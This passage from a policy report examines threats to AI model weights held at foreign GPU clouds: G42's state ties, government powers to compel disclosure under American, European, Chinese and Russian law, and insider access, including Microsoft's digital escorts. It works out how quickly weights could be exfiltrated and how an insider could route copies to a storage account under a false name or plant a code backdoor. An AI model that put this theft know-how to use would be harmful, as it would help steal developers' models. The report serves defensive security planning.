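G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He founded the company in 2018, according to The Wire China. G42 created Core42 in 2023 by merging its cloud business with two other units. G42's investors include Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft.

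A government that wanted a model held at CoreWeave or Nebius would have to serve an order, pressure an owner or recruit an employee, whereas Sheikh Tahnoon, as G42's chairman, could ask for a model held there. No public evidence shows that G42 has copied a customer's model, but its ownership provides almost no separation between the company and a security service that might want one.

The Emirati state also has a record of hacking. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the government and DarkMatter, a firm it controlled, covertly hacked and surveilled journalists and activists for years. DarkMatter dissolved after a 2019 public scandal, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. A developer that counts the UAE among its likely attackers should give this record more weight than anything G42 has done about China.

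Humain has a similar tie to the Saudi state. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article on Gulf data centers during the war with Iran, describes Humain as backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. The company plans more than 6 GW of capacity in the kingdom and hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. New shareholders would dilute the fund's stake, but the Saudi government would still have authority over its sites there.

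### G42's Chinese links, and what it removed

US officials worried mainly that G42 would pass American technology to China. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker under US sanctions, had supplied much of G42's infrastructure. In November 2023, Fortune cited the *New York Times* in reporting that the Biden administration was pressing G42 to cut such ties (Fortune, 2023). The CIA had written a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, who gave up his US citizenship for Emirati citizenship. Xiao denied that sensitive information had leaked, and by December he had promised to phase out purchases of Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023).

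An allegation more serious than buying Chinese equipment became public later. According to Middle East Eye's summary of a *Financial Times* report based on two sources, US intelligence from 2022 indicated that G42 had given technology to Huawei and that China had used it to extend the range of air-to-air missiles.

When CSIS researchers visited the UAE in late 2024, a G42 representative told them the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that most of it had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. This is fairly good evidence about the buildings Microsoft's staff visited, because Microsoft had its own reasons to check.

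The evidence on investments is weaker. G42 said it sold its stakes in the Chinese technology companies ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. *Bloomberg* reported in July 2024 that the holdings had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. CSIS regards this as closer to a reorganization than a true divestment. It also finds it odd that China, which has retaliated against other countries for similar steps, did not publicly complain about the removal of Huawei's equipment. That silence might point to a private understanding, but there is no direct evidence of one.

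For someone renting a GPU, the equipment in G42's data centers matters far more than the shares G42 holds. A small stake in ByteDance doesn't give anyone in Beijing access to G42's servers, but a Huawei server or network switch could contain a flaw that China knows about. The stakes matter mostly because they show how candid G42 was about leaving China.

American intelligence seems to have become more comfortable with G42. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2026, reports that the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess the company. Emirati officials also learned through him what changes Washington wanted, and the operation reportedly helped to ease suspicions. An outside intelligence service is a better judge of G42 than the company itself, but Gannon's main task was to find out whether American technology would reach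 China. That is a separate question from whether Abu Dhabi would leave an American developer's weights alone.

### The assurances given to Microsoft and Washington

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The White House welcomed the investment because it pushed Huawei out, according to Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*.

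An Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement came with the money. Despite its name, it is an agreement between G42 and Microsoft, which they drew up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, as Microsoft (2024) explained when it announced the deal. It covers cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible use of AI. Press reports add some detail:

- G42 may not use Microsoft's services or the AI chips for surveillance.
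- It needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries.
- Contractors that work for the US Defense Department test the Microsoft-operated data centers for weaknesses that China could exploit.

These terms protect American technology from China and from some kinds of misuse, but as reported they contain no promise to refuse an Emirati request for a customer's model. The surveillance ban might cover some such requests, but a customer would have to read the clause to know.

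G42 also told CSIS that it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 security controls from a NIST catalog. The CSIS researchers toured one data center, on a trip the Emirati embassy had helped to arrange, and found nothing to contradict G42's claim that its security matched normal American commercial practice. But commercial practice was not designed to stop a state, and the researchers said they would need much more technical detail to judge whether G42's controls could.

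In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as a pilot that tracks every workload on G42's clusters and lets US partners check in real time who is using the American chips. The system could catch a banned Chinese company renting the chips under a false name, but it is much less likely to catch a G42 administrator copying a legitimate customer's checkpoint, because the customer's job would look normal. It also gives a second government a view of what happens on the machines, so a European developer would want to know what American officials can see.

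### The Abu Dhabi campus in late 2026

G42 is building its largest site with American companies. In May 2025 the US and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with G42 leading a consortium of US partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI.

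Progress on the Stargate campus depends on American chips. The US government cleared G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300-class systems in November 2025, and the first batch of chips had arrived by May 2026. On October 26, 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the campus's first 200 MW as expected that year. Iran has also threatened the campus, a physical danger that most other sites do not face.

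On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries but kept the license requirement for advanced AI chips, with exceptions for named buyers. The buyers named in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) include Emirati government agencies, eight American companies (among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle), and G42 and Core42. G42 and Core42 will lose their exception on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies by then or apply for approval.

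BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help in the campaign against Iran, its investments in America and its own export controls as reasons for the change. G42's place on the list therefore reflects a judgment about foreign policy and the risk of diversion, not a rating of its security.

G42's ownership may soon change. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a September 2026 *Bloomberg* report that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to create a new company in the United States, and G42 had made no final decision. A developer who signs a five-year contract with Core42 today cannot know who will own it for most of that time. A sale to an American buyer would weaken Sheikh Tahnoon's power to instruct the company, but it would leave the machines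 in Abu Dhabi and the engineers and their families within the Emirati government's reach.

### What public documents leave out

Companies write their filings for investors, who care about revenue, debt and voting power. A private company such as Core42 publishes even less. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) calls cloud computing an unregulated market. Customers usually have to ask for the facts that matter most to the security of their model weights.

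**Landlords** are easy to identify for some providers and very hard to identify for others. The property section of CoreWeave's annual report lists countries where it leases data-center space, but no landlords. Core42 rents 20 MW in a converted office building in downtown Minneapolis, where an internet carrier and a bed manufacturer also have offices, according to Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). Sharing a building can be safe if the data halls have their own locks and guards, but the customer should know who controls them.

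A Microsoft customer who chose a UAE region could have ended up in a G42 building while seeing only Microsoft's name on the contract. G42's subsidiary Khazna builds data centers for Microsoft's cloud in the UAE, and Zawya carried the companies' announcement of another 200 MW. When CSIS's researchers visited, the state-owned telecom company e& held 40% of Khazna. That same year, e& had agreed to work with Huawei on energy-efficient networks, including in data centers.

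**Lenders** normally have no login and no reason to enter a data center, but this can change if the borrower stops paying. CoreWeave finances most of its equipment with asset-level debt (loans tied to particular machines and the customer contracts that fund them). After a default, lenders commonly have a right to take over or sell the equipment. A customer needs to know whether they could do so before anyone has wiped the disks, and whether they could appoint a new operator from another country. Knowing the original lender isn't enough, because banks and funds often sell loans to each other.

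**Support contractors and on-call engineers** are the largest gap. Headcounts by country leave out contractors and don't distinguish engineers with administrative rights from other staff, such as accountants. Cloud companies often pass urgent work between time zones, so the engineer who repairs an American server at 3 a.m. may be in Europe or Asia. Core42 (2025) describes its Dublin office as a base for customer delivery and technical leadership, but that description doesn't show whether engineers there can log in to machines in Minneapolis, or whether those in Abu Dhabi can log in to machines in France.

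Security certificates don't fill this gap. CoreWeave holds two common ones, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, and requires its data-center landlords to comply with both. Auditors use these standards to check whether a company has sensible controls and follows them. Neither standard forbids access from any particular country, so a provider can pass both audits with administrators in many countries.

### The list a customer should ask for

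Before signing, a customer should ask for a list of every country from which anyone can obtain privileged access to its machines. A list based only on current account holders would miss the many engineers who have no standing access but can grant it to themselves in an emergency.

For each country, the provider should state:

- which company employs the people there, including contractors and equipment vendors;
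- whether they can reach the control plane, the servers' firmware, the storage or only support tickets;
- whether their access is permanent or needs someone's approval, and where the approver works;
- whether they can enter the building or handle disks.

The list should also cover people who might gain access later, such as a lender after a default or a new owner after a sale. The contract should require the provider to give notice before it adds a country, early enough for the customer to move its weights elsewhere. The customer needs the right to compare the list with the provider's login records, because someone with remote access can log in from a country that isn't on the list.

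A provider may reasonably withhold its employees' names, because they would help a foreign recruiter, but it has much less reason to withhold the countries where those employees work. CoreWeave has data centers in only six countries, but a list of the countries where its own employees work could alone include as many as 20.

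## Which governments can order a provider to hand over a customer's model?

To order a provider to hand over a customer's data, a government normally needs a legal basis in either the data's location or a company's control over them. If the data are on its territory, its police can enter the building and copy the disks. If a company under its jurisdiction has "possession, custody or control" of the data, the government can order that company to retrieve them from anywhere in the world.

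No government is publicly known to have ordered a cloud provider to hand over a customer's model weights. Legislators wrote most of the laws below for emails, phone calls and business records, so a lawyer would have to argue from the text that they also cover model weights.

### Location and control

Before cloud computing existed, American courts could order a company to hand over records it controlled in other countries. In the early 1980s, prosecutors working with a grand jury on a drug trafficking investigation subpoenaed the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records held at its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign law forbade it to comply. The court held it in contempt, and an appeals court upheld the decision.

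Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control"*, plot such cases on two axes: legal control, roughly the right to demand the data, and day-to-day control, the practical ability to retrieve them. Full control of either kind is usually enough for an American court to order a company to produce the data. They intend the graph as an aid to understanding, not a formula, and note that courts tend to demand less from a non-party than from a party to the case.

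Legal control and day-to-day control of a GPU cloud often belong to different companies. A parent company usually has legal control of its subsidiary's machines even if nobody at headquarters can log in to them. An engineering subsidiary that runs the control plane may have day-to-day control of every machine without owning any. A developer therefore can't settle who controls the machines just by picking a data center in a trusted country. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025) argues on broader grounds that governments deciding which clouds to trust should not start with location rules and should prefer criteria that verifiably improve security.

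Belgium, like the United States, has used control this way. Its courts have ordered Yahoo and Skype to produce evidence they held outside the country.

### American warrants and the CLOUD Act

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether a US warrant could reach emails that Microsoft held in Ireland. The Act's central clause requires a provider to disclose data in its possession, custody or control, whether the data are inside or outside the United States. It applies to any "remote computing service". Chapter 121 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines this as computer storage or processing offered to the public over an electronic communications system, which describes a GPU cloud well.

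Federal and state investigators can use this power, but only in criminal cases. Swire and Daskal, in a set of questions and answers about the Act, explain that access to content takes a warrant from an independent judge. The judge must find probable cause that a specific crime occurred and that the place to be searched contains evidence of it. The procedure itself is in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* section, and three of its details matter to a developer:

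- An investigator with a warrant does not have to notify the customer.
- The customer cannot sue a provider for complying.
- Investigators can require a provider to preserve evidence for 90 days, and then for another 90, before any court has approved disclosure. A checkpoint that the developer thinks it has deleted could survive that way.

The section's wording may cover model weights, even though they are not messages. It applies to communications that a customer sends to the service and to material created "by means of computer processing" of those communications, as long as the provider holds it only to supply storage or processing. A developer uploads code and training data, and the rented machines turn them into weights, which a prosecutor could argue is the processing the section describes. The developer's lawyer could answer that training a model doesn't communicate anything to anyone.

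The answer may make little practical difference, because prosecutors can also use ordinary subpoenas and search warrants, which apply whether or not the data are communications. Trade secrecy is rarely a complete defense to these, and courts more often protect a secret by restricting who may see it. The most likely lawful reason to ask for weights would be that the model is itself evidence, for example when a startup is accused of copying a rival's model.

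A foreign provider is subject to US jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Memorandum* (2024) lists three kinds of company over which American courts have jurisdiction: a US legal entity, a foreign company with a US office, and a foreign company with sufficient other contacts there. The law firm HSF Kramer's *US DOJ issues white paper addressing CLOUD Act* (2019) summarizes the Justice Department's position that the CLOUD Act brought no new foreign companies under US jurisdiction. In the department's view, the Act codifies an old principle that a company subject to US jurisdiction must produce "data the company controls" (quoted in Hunton's *DOJ releases a white paper on the CLOUD Act*). Swire and Daskal say that a US court cannot issue a warrant to a company outside American territory. Investigators seeking data from a Dutch provider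 would therefore serve its American subsidiary and argue about what that subsidiary controls.

The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask the court to cancel an order that would make it break foreign law, but only if the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States. The foreign country must also have an agreement with the United States under the Act. A provider therefore cannot use this procedure when the customer is an American developer. It can still raise other objections, including asking the court to weigh the two countries' interests under older common law.

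Swire and Daskal explain that US law also bars US providers from disclosing the content of communications to a foreign government, even one with a valid order from its own courts, unless that government has an agreement with the United States that permits it. This gives an American-owned cloud provider a legal reason to refuse, but only if model weights count as communications. A developer that argued weights are not communications, in order to resist an American warrant, would weaken its protection against other governments.

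### American foreign-intelligence orders

Intelligence agencies have a separate power that doesn't require a crime. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to target foreigners abroad for up to a year at a time. A special court approved the procedures but not each target.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) reports that Section 702 was automatically repealed on June 12, 2026, when Congress let it lapse, but that existing directives to providers stay in force until they expire. Lawmakers have said the FISA court approved a year's surveillance in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), on the community news site anoni.net, cites a calculation that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. At the start of December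 2026, Congress was still arguing over renewal.

In the meantime, companies can challenge a directive before the same court, but they face fines of $250,000 a day or more if they defy a valid one, according to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group. The court's orders are classified, so a customer would not normally learn of one.

Before the repeal, the U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States* covered remote computing services by name. From 2024, it also covered almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The law firm ZwillGen warned that an earlier draft of that clause would apparently cover data centers, colocation companies and business landlords. The enacted version exempted places such as hotels, homes and restaurants, but not data centers. The government could therefore send a directive to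 a GPU cloud provider's landlord as well as to the provider.

The larger limits are on whom the agencies may target and why. Section 702 forbids intentionally targeting Americans, including American companies, anywhere in the world, but it gives a French developer in Paris no such protection. The court had authorized collection on only four subjects, which *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* lists as counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international narcotics. A private French laboratory fits none of these well, though one that builds models for the French defense ministry might fall under "foreign governments". If Section 702 expires for good, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

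### Powers outside the United States

The laws in this table differ most in who can say no before the provider has to comply.

| Law | Who orders | What they may demand | Independent control | Secrecy | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Courts and prosecutors of member states | Stored data for a criminal case | A judge issues or approves each order for content | Provider keeps the order confidential; authorities may delay telling the person concerned | Any covered provider serving the EU, wherever the data are |
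| Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 | Minister, for the two intelligence services | Stored data, interception, help with decryption | An expert committee reviews the most intrusive powers, with binding effect | Strict | Orders bind companies in the Netherlands; hacking may target machines abroad |
| Finnish intelligence laws of 2019 | Civilian and military intelligence | Interception, including cable traffic that crosses the border | Helsinki District Court for the main powers | Strict; the target may learn later | Duties fall mainly on companies in Finland |
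| UK Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | A secretary of state | Technical ability to carry out warrants, including removal of the operator's own encryption | A judicial commissioner approves | Operator may not reveal the notice | Can include foreign operators serving the UK |
| Israeli communications, wiretap and security-service laws | Prime minister or another minister in security cases | Interception, call and connection records, technical access to networks | A court for criminal wiretaps; ministers for security ones | Strict | Mainly companies licensed or present in Israel |
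| China's National Intelligence Law | Intelligence agencies | "Support, assistance and cooperation" | No court approval | Duty to keep intelligence secrets | Chinese organizations and citizens, with no stated territorial limit |
| Russian surveillance and data-storage laws | Federal Security Service (FSB) and other agencies | Direct connection to networks, stored messages, decryption keys | Courts authorize interception, but the provider need not see the order | Strict | Companies operating in Russia or serving users there |

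**The EU regulation** began to apply on August 18, 2026. It lets a court in one member state send an order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation defines content as any digital data other than subscriber and traffic data, which includes model weights. It covers services for which data storage is a defining component, so a managed cluster with object storage probably qualifies, while a bare server might not. Investigators can generally use it to obtain content only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and it gives intelligence agencies no powers.

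**Dutch intelligence law** fits a GPU cloud better than its language about communications suggests, because it covers companies that store or process data for the users of a communication service as well as those that carry messages. It also lets the intelligence services hack into computers. A review committee, most of whose members must be former judges, can block a minister's permission. For investigations of states with offensive cyber programs, a temporary law in force since July 2024 has replaced some of this advance review with supervision during the operation.

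**Finland's powers** over cable traffic are less useful for obtaining weights than physical access to equipment, since a developer will normally encrypt a checkpoint before sending it across the border. In a criminal case, Finnish police can search premises and copy or seize equipment, regardless of who owns the company.

**A British technical capability notice** requires an operator to build or keep the means to carry out a later warrant, which might authorize interception or hacking. The notice itself doesn't require the operator to hand over data. The Investigatory Powers Act defines a communication to include data of any description, and a telecommunications service to include help with storing communications, so the British government can argue from the text that the Act covers a cloud holding model weights.

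The main security powers in **Israeli law** apply to licensed telecom companies, which do not include an engineering office that maintains servers in another country. A court could still order people in Israel to produce material for a criminal investigation. After October 2023, Israel also adopted a temporary law that let security agencies give binding instructions to hosting and digital-service companies facing serious cyberattacks. Such an agency might get lawful access to a GPU cloud's systems during a cyberattack.

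**China's National Intelligence Law** has the broadest wording of these. Article 7 obliges organizations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with law", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require their help. Neither article limits this help to handing over messages, so model weights are not excluded. Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 adds to more specific statutes, and there is no public record of the authorities using it to obtain data that a Chinese company held abroad. But a company that wanted to refuse could not first challenge the demand in an independent court, and the law punishes obstruction.

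**Russia's interception system** relies on equipment that lets the security services connect directly to a provider's network. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against this arrangement in *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), partly because the services could technically intercept communications without showing anyone a court order. Laws passed in 2016 require telecom companies to store the content of messages for up to six months and online messaging services to hand over decryption keys. Hosting companies came under the interception rules more recently. Separate rules on storing Russians' personal data inside Russia have little to do with model weights.

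Russia's use of its powers is documented. The FSB demanded encryption keys from the messaging company Telegram, which refused, and a Russian court ordered the service blocked in 2018. In 2019 the business newspaper RBC reported that the FSB had asked Yandex for the keys to its mail and file-storage services. This history helps explain why the sale of Yandex's Russian business mattered.

The lack of a known order for model weights is weak evidence that there has never been one, because nearly every law in the table prohibits or discourages providers from disclosing orders. Until recently, governments also had little reason to demand weights, because few models were valuable enough to risk a dispute with an ally.

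### One training run, four countries

Suppose an American developer trains a model on a managed cluster from a Dutch-owned provider. A Finnish subsidiary runs the data center, an Israeli subsidiary employs the engineers who maintain the control plane, and an American subsidiary signs the contract.

| State | Whom it can order | What it could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The developer; the provider's American subsidiary | The weights, from the developer itself; from the subsidiary, contracts, billing records and any data it can retrieve from Finland |
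| Netherlands | The parent company | The weights, if the parent has administrative access or can instruct people who do; otherwise records and management decisions |
| Finland | The operating subsidiary and anyone else in the building | Disks and servers; the weights too, if the operator can decrypt them |
| Israel | The engineering subsidiary and its staff | Technically, anything their logins can reach; legally, much less unless a court or emergency power applies |

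The provider's nationality hardly matters when the United States government wants a customer's model. A prosecutor who wants an American developer's weights can serve the developer, which has them and understands them. Investigators would have reason to go to the provider instead only if they wanted to keep the request secret from the developer.

If they did, the argument would be about how much control the American subsidiary has. It normally has no legal right to give its Dutch parent orders. But if its support engineers can log in to the Finnish machines at night, they have the day-to-day control that Hemmings and colleagues describe, and a court might well order them to use it. A provider can reduce this risk by giving each region separate administrators, but repairs will be slower.

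The EU's Data Act, whose cloud rules took effect in September 2025, requires providers to take adequate measures to prevent non-EU governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU when access would conflict with European or national law. Model weights are mostly non-personal data. If an order seems to involve trade secrets, the provider may ask a national authority for an opinion. It must generally tell the customer before complying, unless that would undermine a criminal investigation. If an American warrant conflicted with this rule, the provider would have to violate one or persuade a court to relax the other.

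Of the three foreign states, the Netherlands has the strongest legal basis for ordering the provider to hand over a model, because its orders bind the parent company. Dutch intelligence could ask for the weights only as part of an investigation within its statutory tasks, not merely because they were valuable. It would also need a minister's permission and, for the intrusive powers, the review committee's agreement.

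Finnish police could seize the servers without anyone's cooperation, but unplugging a server would clear its memory and leave only the data on its disks. If the developer has encrypted the disks with keys the provider doesn't have, the police would need a server that is still running or help from someone who can log in. That person could be one of the engineers in Israel, whom a Finnish order can't bind directly.

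The Israeli state has the weakest legal claim to the data, since its telecom powers don't obviously apply. It may still have the best technical access, because the people with the most useful logins live under its jurisdiction. A government's powers over an individual engineer are separate from its powers to give orders to an employer.

In this example, more than four governments could issue orders to the provider. Under the e-Evidence rules, a judge in any EU country except Denmark could order it to produce stored data. The authorities where the provider is established can refuse some orders, for instance when the conduct is not a crime there. Britain could give the provider a notice if the provider also had British customers. Russia and China have no company to serve with an order, so they would have to work through an owner or employee, or resort to hacking.

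### Orders that take control or stop the service

A government can also take control of a company's decisions instead of demanding its data. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch minister of economic affairs used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law, to give himself the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. For up to a year, Nexperia could not move assets, technology or staff without permission. He said he feared that the company's technology and production capacity would leave Europe.

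The next day, the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that handles disputes inside Dutch companies, went further. At the request of other Nexperia executives, it suspended the Chinese chief executive. It also appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and put almost all of Wingtech's shares under a trustee's management, so Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer run it.

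China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which finish most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The minister suspended his order on November 19, but the court's measures stayed in place.

A Dutch-owned GPU cloud is subject to the same court. It is less certain that the 1952 act would apply, because it concerns goods, and a minister would have to argue that it covers servers or the service of renting them out. Neither intervention gave the state a copy of Nexperia's designs, and a court-appointed director would have no more right than any other manager to copy a customer's weights. For a customer, the more realistic dangers are a sudden change in who may approve access and a dispute between governments that stops deliveries of spare parts or new chips.

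Sanctions can stop a service faster than a takeover can. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft soon restored the service. A developer facing a similar cutoff in the middle of a training run would want a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere, but would then have to protect another copy of the weights.

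### Do allied courts and diplomacy restrain these powers?

Open orders from allied governments probably pose little risk to an American developer. They need a legal purpose, usually go before a judge or independent reviewer, and leave records that could leak. If the Netherlands or Finland became known for taking customers' models, it would lose data-center investment and anger the US government.

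Hemmings and colleagues point to similar restraints on the United States, which French companies had accused of using the CLOUD Act for economic espionage. They cite an analysis that found this highly unlikely, given American criminal procedure, diplomatic interests, the law against economic espionage and a 2014 presidential directive on surveillance. The directive barred collecting foreign trade secrets to help American companies compete, and a 2022 executive order repeated the rule, but both allowed such collection to protect the national security of the United States or its allies. That exception could easily cover a foreign frontier model, so the argument is much stronger against commercial theft than against collection by a government that sees the model as a security matter.

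Apple's dispute with Britain shows that diplomacy can work after an order becomes public. In early 2025 the press reported a secret British notice demanding access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users abroad. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users instead of weakening it for everyone. American officials protested, and in August the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October the press had reported a new notice limited to British users. The pressure seems to have protected foreign users, but only because someone leaked the first notice, and a GPU cloud with a few dozen large customers attracts far less attention than Apple.

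Covert collection avoids most of these restraints. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, had hacked Belgacom, the main telecom company in Belgium, a NATO ally. Other documents described GCHQ and its American counterpart, the NSA, copying traffic between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centers, although American agencies could already serve both companies with orders. Neither operation targeted model weights, and many companies have since encrypted their internal links. But allied governments accepted the diplomatic risk of spying on each other's companies when they expected to go undetected.

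The legal checks on such operations also protect foreigners less. A Dutch or British reviewer decides whether a hack is lawful, necessary and proportionate under domestic law, and the American developer never gets to argue its side. A contract can require the provider to contest every order and to tell the customer whenever the law allows, but these terms don't help if the provider hasn't noticed the operation.

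## What can engineers and support staff abroad do to a customer's model?

An engineer in another country who has the right login can copy a customer's model in less than an hour. An engineer without that login may still be able to write software that copies it later. Most GPU clouds employ both kinds of engineer, often in several countries.

### Jobs that carry privileged access

Keeping a large cluster running takes several kinds of specialist, and their access differs.

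| Job | Ordinary work | Can they read a customer's data? | Can they change what runs later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-plane developer | Writes the software that creates and configures machines | Often not directly | Yes, potentially for every customer |
| Cluster repair engineer | Finds failed GPUs and network links, restarts jobs | Often, with administrator rights on the servers | Yes, on the machines they repair |
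| Storage administrator | Maintains disks and object storage | Yes, unless the customer encrypted the files with its own keys | Sometimes |
| Firmware engineer | Prepares updates for the software built into servers | Seldom directly | Yes, below the operating system, where customers can rarely look |
| On-call support engineer | Fixes urgent problems at any hour | Often, for the length of the emergency | Sometimes, through emergency fixes |

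Providers divide this work differently, and fewer of these people can reach a customer's data on bare machines than on a managed cluster.

A customer who asks only who can log in to its machines will miss developers who change the provider's code. Anyone who reads data on a customer's machine needs a login, and logins leave records that the customer can compare with the provider's list of countries. Developers who only change code may never log in to that machine. A colleague reviews the change, and an automated system releases it, perhaps weeks later. The code then runs under the provider's own system account.

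Such an attacker can be patient. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a compression program included in many versions of Linux, until the project trusted them to publish new releases, and then hid a back door in one. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 after noticing that his logins were taking half a second too long. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or whether a state was involved.

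Changing code is the harder way to steal a model, since the change has to get past a reviewer and work on a machine the engineer can't see. But it can reach many customers at once, and it can look like an honest mistake if someone finds it.

### How long copying takes

Take a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The weights then occupy 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, copying them takes

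16,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

Servers in GPU clusters often have much faster links than this. At 100 gigabits per second, the copy would take under three minutes if the disks at both ends could read and write that fast. A thief could cut the amount of data to a quarter by first compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality.

A training checkpoint can be several times larger than the weights because it also records the state of the training process. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need to copy that state.

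Downloading 2 terabytes to an apartment at 100 megabits per second would take almost two days, but the engineer could avoid this delay by telling the server to send the files to a storage account rented under a false name. The engineer's distance from the data center therefore gives no protection, but a limit on how fast data can leave the cluster does, as does an alarm that someone answers within minutes.

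### Microsoft's digital escorts

For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department, the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed in July 2025. The systems held the most sensitive government data below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

The Defense Department required people who handled such data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft's engineers worked all over the world, with large operations in India, China and the European Union. According to Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with the government, defense officials suggested hiring Americans to maintain the federal cloud. Microsoft considered that too expensive. Around 2016, it instead began using digital escorts, US workers with security clearances who enter commands for foreign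 engineers without clearance.

In a typical session, an engineer in China took on a repair ticket and an escort in the United States picked it up. The two met on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's system. Since its foreign engineers couldn't read the machine themselves, Microsoft could say they had "no direct access" to customer data or systems, even though they wrote the commands the escort ran.

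The escorts were supposed to notice anything malicious, but most were unable to. A January 2025 advertisement from Insight Global, one of the staffing companies that hired them, offered pay starting at $18 an hour. It required a "secret" clearance but listed technical skills only as preferred. Many escorts were former military personnel with little programming experience. Even a good programmer would have struggled, because the work covered many products and often only the people who had built a product knew how to fix it. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said an escort would have "no idea" if a script named "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful.

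The problem seems to be that the escorts couldn't read the code, not that they were overworked. One escort described a team of about 50 people who handled hundreds of sessions a month with engineers in China. That is probably fewer than 20 sessions per person, although the team also supervised engineers in other countries.

The idea of an escort came from guidelines NIST had written years earlier for repairs inside secure buildings. NIST required the escort to be "technically qualified" as well as cleared. Microsoft kept the clearance requirement but mostly dropped the technical one.

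Microsoft and some of the escort system's designers defended it. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president, said that training, audit logs and other controls left minimal risk. Microsoft also used software to scan code for vulnerabilities, and an employee in the United States checked requests in an internal review called Lockbox. Erickson thought a malicious engineer could disrupt only a limited number of systems, and said escorting at least provided "a recording and a witness". These controls would probably have caught clumsy attacks. The escort who spoke to ProPublica expected a malicious update to be caught eventually but had "no idea" whether that would happen before it did damage.

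People inside the program had objected for years. A former Microsoft employee who worked on security strategy opposed the program before it began. The escort repeatedly raised the skills gap with Microsoft. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024, and the inspector general of the department's IT agency interviewed him under oath. The inspector general closed the case and passed the matter to the agency's management.

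### What Microsoft told the Pentagon

Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed escorting to the government and that the government had approved it. ProPublica later obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted in February 2025. Microsoft explained two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan that screened operators escorted "non-screened personnel" who needed access. It did not mention China or disclose that some of those personnel were foreigners working in other countries. It also left out that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company.

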